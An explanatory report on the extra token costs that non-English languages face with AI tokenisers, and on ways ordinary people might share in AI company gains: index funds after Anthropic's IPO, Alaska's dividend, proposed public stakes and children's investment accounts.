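Language also affects what AI costs. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens. To build a tokeniser, developers usually start with single bytes, the smallest units in which computers store text. A computer finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of writing, makes that pair a new token and repeats this until it has, for example, 100,000 tokens. If the sample is mostly English, common English words soon become single tokens, while Hindi words stay in many small pieces.

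Suppliers charge by the token, so a language that needs more tokens for the same content costs more to use. It also takes up more of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. *Inherited Weights (2026)* defines a language's premium as the number of tokens a text needs in that language divided by the number it needs in English. With a premium of two, the same content costs twice as much as in English and takes up twice as much of the window.

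In 2023, Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. That same year, Ahia and colleagues showed that the cost of using a commercial API for equivalent content varied about tenfold between languages, according to *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026).

Newer tokenisers have narrowed the gap considerably, but not for every language. Arimbur and colleagues counted tokens in 2,009 sentences that professional translators had put into 25 combinations of Indian language and script. These are some of the premiums they found:

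| Tokeniser | Hindi | Odia | Santali | Median of all 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.78 | 12.48 | 12.76 | 4.98 |
| GPT-4o | 1.57 | 5.01 | 13.72 | 1.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.81 | 5.58 | 6.44 | 3.00 |
| Sarvam 105B | 1.31 | 1.43 | 1.81 | 1.53 |

For a farm-advice service in Odisha, an eastern Indian state where most people speak Odia, one chat on GPT-4o might take 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English, but about 4,000 and 2,000 in Odia. At $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the chat costs 0.6 cents in English and about three cents in Odia. For 100,000 chats a month, the bill is $600 in English and about $3,000 in Odia. GPT-4o's context window of 128,000 tokens holds the equivalent of only about 25,500 English tokens when the text is in Odia, so a long conversation exceeds it about five times sooner. A cap of 8,000 output tokens a minute would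 allow 20 English answers of this length but just under four in Odia.

If the service switched to Sarvam's model, the same month of chats in Odia would cost about ₹5,100 ($55), less than a tenth of the cost in English on GPT-4o. Price differences between models can therefore matter more than the premium, at least if the cheaper model gives equally good advice, which Arimbur and colleagues did not test. They work for a company that has built its own tokeniser for Indian languages, so they have an interest in the problem, but they have published their counts for others to check.

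*Measuring the Tokenization Premium (2026)* found that every non-English language it tested needed more tokens than English with every tokeniser. The alphabet doesn't fully explain this premium, since the highest on GPT-4o was for Yoruba, a West African language written in Latin letters. Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o but about 4.5 times as many on two open-weight models. A school that downloads an open model to avoid API charges may therefore need more computing power to run it in Bengali.

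Google's tokeniser seems to treat languages most evenly. In *M-GATE (2026)*, a comparison of several developers' models, the highest premium for Google's tokeniser was at most 3.4, while Mistral's and Nvidia's reached about 13 for Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. Recent Claude models also had fairly low premiums, but partly because their tokeniser was less efficient in English, fitting about 3.1 characters into each token compared with 4.2 to 4.8 for the others. At the same price per token, English text would cost at least a third more on these Claude models. A developer can therefore raise the cost of using a model, or make its languages look more equal, by changing the tokeniser without changing the listed price.

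With GPT-4's tokeniser, Hindi speakers could reduce the premium by typing in Latin letters, which needed 60% fewer tokens than the same text in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, Latin letters need 8% more tokens than Devanagari, which removes a financial reason for developers to steer Hindi speakers away from their own script.

A tokeniser is hard to change once a model exists, because the model has learned a separate set of numbers for each token. DeepSeek's V4 models split ordinary text exactly as V3 did, so Marathi text still costs three times as much as the same text in English. Developers can choose a better mix of languages for the next tokeniser, but the number of tokens is limited, so giving more to one language leaves fewer for the others.

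A supplier could equalise the bills sooner by charging less per token for Odia. It would have to absorb the cost of the extra computing or charge English speakers slightly more, as farms on a busy road helped pay for the line along a sparser one. The Odia service would save $2,400 a month on GPT-4o, but its conversations would still fill the context window five times as fast.

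## Owning a share of AI companies automatically

Cheaper models save money for the people who use AI, but they don't give those people a share of AI companies. If the farm-advice service in Odisha cuts its bill by switching models, its new supplier's shareholders still receive the gains from ownership.

Owning a share matters most to people whose work AI replaces. Suppose a company pays a call-centre worker $40,000 a year and replaces her with an AI service that costs $5,000 a year. She can use a free chatbot to look for another job, but the company's owners keep the $35,000 saved each year, unless competition forces them to lower their prices, and the AI supplier gets the other $5,000. She would share in either gain only if she owned part of the company that received it.

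### How index funds come to own Anthropic

An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, roughly in proportion to each company's size, and changes its holdings when the list changes. Many workplace pension plans use such funds as their default, so a worker can end up owning a little of Anthropic without ever having heard of it.

Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026 at $83 a share, and trading began on 19 November. Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) sets out how long a very large newly listed company must wait to join each index. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) gives the dates for the Russell 1000 and the Nasdaq-100.

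| Index | Usual wait for a very large new company | Anthropic's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Morningstar US Total Stock Market | 5 trading days | Late November 2026 |
| MSCI indexes | 10 trading days | Early December 2026 |
| Russell 1000 | 5 trading days | 11 December 2026, with a scheduled review |
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days | 21 December 2026 |
| S&P 500 | 12 months, plus a record of profit | November 2027 at the earliest |

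Newly listed companies used to wait months to join the Nasdaq-100. Some index providers relaxed their rules in 2026, before the rocket company SpaceX went public, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). The S&P 500 still requires a profit both in the latest quarter and over the latest four quarters combined.

Early entry into an index gives funds only a small holding, because most indexes count only the shares the public can buy. Anthropic's offering was about $93.5 billion, or roughly 8.5% of the company. Before the listing, Vanguard estimated that Anthropic would make up 0.05% to 0.15% of its total US stock market fund, and the size of the offering suggests a figure in the upper part of that range.

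The median balance in the American workplace plans that Vanguard administers was about $38,000 at the end of 2024. A saver with all of that in the total-market fund would have got about $50 of Anthropic shares at the offer price. By 3 December, when the shares closed at $121.04, the holding would have been worth a little over $70. A saver with the same balance in an S&P 500 fund would have held no Anthropic shares.

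The holding should grow as founders, employees and early investors sell. If half of the company's shares eventually counted as publicly available, they would make up about 1% of the total-market fund at the 3 December price, or roughly $400 for the same saver. But the fund would buy most of those shares as they became available, at the price at that time, so the saver would miss any earlier gains.

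Some people object that the rules make savers buy without considering the price. Liverance (2026), in *Your Index Funds Will Soon Be Forced to Buy This $1.4 Trillion*, accepts that "forced to own it" fairly describes people in the funds with fast entry. Traders know roughly when the funds must buy, so they can buy first and sell to the funds at a higher price. Analysts at Berenberg expected index funds to buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic shares in the first month.

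The evidence so far is mixed. SpaceX shares fell by nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq-100 in July, according to The Queenslander's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026). But Anthropic shares closed below their offer price on 25 November, around when the total-market funds were due to buy, so those funds may have paid less than IPO investors did.

Vanguard replies that small initial weights limit the damage from any one listing, and that an index meant to represent the market should include its largest companies. Vanguard has an interest in this debate because it sells index funds, but its argument about weights is sound. If the total-market fund overpaid by 10%, the median saver would lose about $5. Small weights also mean that fast entry does little to spread the gains from ownership.

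### Who owns shares, and who gained before the listing

Many people have no pension fund to buy shares for them. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, 58% of American families owned some shares, directly or through funds and retirement accounts. The share of families was 95% in the top tenth by income and 34% in the bottom half.

The amounts are much more unequal. The Federal Reserve estimates that in mid-2025 the richest tenth of households owned about 87% of shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half about 1%. If $100 billion of AI gains were divided in the same proportions, each household in the richest tenth would get about $6,500 and each household in the poorer half about $15. These estimates leave out 401(k) accounts, which are spread more evenly, so the real gap is somewhat narrower.

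Savers in index funds also bought into Anthropic after much of its increase in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, notes that investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025. At the IPO's offer price, it was worth about $1.5 trillion. Early shares gained less than those figures suggest, because part of the increase was new money from investors. Still, the venture firm Sound Ventures turned $435 million into about $7 billion.

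Employees did even better in proportion to what they paid. They held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*), so each option was worth about $80 at the offer price. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined holdings of about 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of $44 million each.

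Each of the seven founders had shares worth about $20 billion the day after the listing. All have pledged 80% to philanthropic causes, which would total about $114 billion at that day's price. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders will choose the causes.

The largest gains went to Amazon and Google. In *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, Lichtenberg (2026) calculates that the two companies had invested roughly $51 billion and had a paper gain of about $260 billion at the offer price. Some of this reached ordinary savers, because index funds own Amazon and Google. Liverance gives the example of a retired engineer with $1.2 million in three index funds. He would get about $985 of Anthropic directly, but he already held about $2,500 of it through Amazon, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

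Amazon and Google also earn money from Anthropic as suppliers. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $231 billion with them over the next decade, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of cloud companies, which keep a fee. A broad index fund owns part of both Anthropic and the cloud companies, so it shares in gains that a public stake in Anthropic alone would miss.

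### Alaska's yearly dividend

Alaska pays residents from a public fund whether or not they have savings. When oil began bringing in large sums in the 1970s, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The first deposit, in 1977, was $734,000. The fund invests in shares, bonds, property and other assets around the world, and by 2025 it held more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident.

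Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982. To qualify, a person must have lived in the state for the whole of the previous calendar year and intend to stay. Residents apply between January and March, and parents apply for their children. A little over 600,000 people usually qualify, and they all get the same amount. Having to apply makes the dividend a weaker default than an automatic payment, but the form is familiar and the rule is simple.

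Under a formula set by a 1982 law, the state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total and divides half of that among the recipients. If the fund earned $4 billion a year, the total would be $20 billion, of which $2.1 billion would go to dividends. With 600,000 recipients, each would get $3,500.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on the share of people in work, although critics of cash payments often expect people to work less. Part-time work did rise by 1.8 percentage points. They compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that had followed similar trends before the dividend began in 1982. Employment probably held up partly because people spend the dividend in local shops, which then hire more staff. The study is weak evidence about much larger payments, because few people could give up a job for $1,000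 or $2,000 a year.

The dividend also reduces poverty. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska estimated in 2016 that it kept 15,000 to 25,000 people a year above the poverty line. That is a large effect for a state of about 740,000 people. The payment makes the most difference in remote villages where jobs are scarce.

Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend was easier to cut than many Alaskans expected. The state has no income tax or general sales tax, and it had relied on oil for most of its budget. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, so residents received $1,022 each instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend needed a yearly appropriation like any other spending, even though state law set a formula for calculating it.

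Legislators have since chosen the amount each year, usually well below the formula. In 2018 they also began using the fund's earnings to pay for the government, and they limited the total they could withdraw for both dividends and government spending. A larger dividend now leaves less money for schools and roads. In 2025 residents got $1,000, when the formula would have given them about $3,800. The first dividend was also $1,000, but that amount bought more than three times as much then.

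Cutting the dividend was defensible, because the alternatives were new taxes, worse public services or spending the fund's savings too quickly. But the cut took the same amount from everybody, so a family of four on $30,000 lost a far larger share of its income than one on $300,000. The constitution protects the fund's principal, but only an ordinary law protects the dividend, so the fund has kept growing while the dividend has depended on each year's budget.

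### The 2026 proposals for public stakes

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI companies and distribute the proceeds to American citizens, according to the Miami Herald's *Explainer-Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*. Anthropic said it was exploring a "digital dividend", which would pay Americans from taxes on the AI sector without requiring the government to own shares.

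Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI offered to donate 1% to 5% of its equity, after more than a year of talks with White House officials. Taxpayers would not have to buy these shares. But the plan depends on OpenAI's willingness to donate, much as the Windfall Clause depends on companies agreeing to sign, and if the fund held only OpenAI's shares, its value would depend on that one company.

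A tax that companies pay in shares instead of cash would not depend on their generosity. Two law professors, including Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University, proposed such a tax. For example, a company with 95 million shares could issue another 5 million to a public fund. The fund would then own 5% of the company, and the company would have spent no cash. Existing shareholders, including pension savers, would bear the cost because their stake would fall from 100% to 95%.

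Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger transfer, in which big AI firms would give the government a 50% stake and seats on their boards. To reach 50% by issuing new shares, a company would have to double its number of shares. Investors who expected such a tax would pay less for shares, which could make it harder for new AI companies to raise money.

The government could also ask for shares in return for funding, as it did when it took 10% of the chip maker Intel. The public would then bear the investment's risk, and nobody would receive a payment unless Congress created one. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, reported in June that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans equity in AI companies.

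### What a stake would pay each person

OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion in June 2026. At $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $147 for each of 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each person would get $7.35 a year. With a 1% stake, each would get $1.47.

The fund would probably have to sell shares to pay even that, because AI developers that need cash for computing are unlikely to pay dividends soon. Its stake would shrink every year, though the remaining shares might rise in value.

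A larger stake, half of both OpenAI and Anthropic, would be worth $1.29 trillion and pay about $190 a person each year if the transfer did not lower the share prices. This values OpenAI at $1 trillion and Anthropic at $1.58 trillion, its value on 3 December. To match Alaska's $1,000 payment, a fund would need $6.8 trillion, more than two and a half times the companies' combined value.

Supporters can reply that these companies may become far more valuable, and that a fund should buy in before they do. Alaska's fund also started small. If OpenAI's value rose tenfold, the 5% stake would pay about $73 a year. That still wouldn't replace a lost wage, but it would help most if AI moved a large part of the economy's income from wages to profits, as many workers fear. The small sums are a good reason to include chip makers and cloud companies in the fund.

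Valuation is a problem for some of these schemes. A government that buys a stake in a private company can pay too much, and a cash tax on the company's value requires somebody to estimate that value. A tax paid in shares avoids most of this, because a company can hand over 5% of its shares without anyone estimating what they are worth. Their value still matters when the fund sells them. Gerry Tsoukalas of Oxford University told Cameron that Anthropic has to grow into a valuation that assumes it "wins at absolutely everything".

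The harder objection is that the government would regulate companies it partly owns. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, warned that Intel-style deals would make officials care more about their investment than the public interest. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises a similar concern about OpenAI's offer. If a safety agency considered delaying a model and the share price fell 10%, the public's $50 billion stake would lose $5 billion. OpenAI might also expect gentler treatment than a rival that had donated nothing.

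Shares without votes, managed by an independent fund, would keep officials out of the company's decisions. Bearer-Friend says the proposed tax would not give the government a controlling stake. But non-voting shares also lose value when a regulator acts, so the government would still have a financial motive not to regulate the company. Sanders sees control as an advantage, because he wants the public to be able to "stop what's bad and benefit from the financial gains of AI". Board seats could help with that, but they would also make officials partly responsible for the products they are supposed to regulate.

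The larger the dividend, the more serious this conflict becomes. Hardly any voter would oppose a safety rule to keep a dividend of $7 a year, but some might for $190, and many would for $1,000. A diversified fund would reduce the problem, since one company's delay would barely change the payment.

### Investment accounts for children

A July 2025 US law set up "Trump Accounts", which let children own shares from birth through low-cost index funds of mainly American companies. The Treasury puts $1,000 into the account of each eligible US citizen born from 2025 to 2028. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, and the money generally stays in the account until the year the child turns 18.

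The Treasury makes its deposit only after a parent or another authorised adult requests the account, by filing the tax agency's Form 4547 or using an online version. The money is then invested automatically, but the parents most likely to miss the request are those who don't file tax returns or follow financial news. Maine had this problem with a $500 college grant for babies. About 40% of families signed up when they had to apply, so the foundation that paid for the grant began giving it automatically.

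The accounts avoid the conflict over regulation because children, not the government, own the shares. They also spread the risk across hundreds of companies. But they give each child very little of the newest AI companies. A child whose account holds an S&P 500 fund will own no Anthropic shares directly until at least November 2027. In a total-market fund, $1,000 would have bought about $1.30 of Anthropic shares at the offer price.

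The equal start does not last either. At a return of 6% a year after inflation, the $1,000 would grow to about $2,850 in 18 years. If a family also added $5,000 every year, the account would hold about $157,000. People born before 2025, including the call-centre worker who lost her job, get no Treasury deposit.

Opening the accounts automatically would be fairly easy, since nearly all American babies get a Social Security number soon after birth. Britain did this with its Child Trust Funds, for children born between 2002 and 2011, by opening an account for any child whose parents had not done so within a year. In 2024 the British tax authority reported that more than 670,000 people aged 18 to 22 had not claimed their accounts, which were worth about £2,200 on average. Many probably did not know the accounts existed, so a government that opens an account automatically may also have to find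 its owner 18 years later, or pay the money straight into a bank account the owner already uses.
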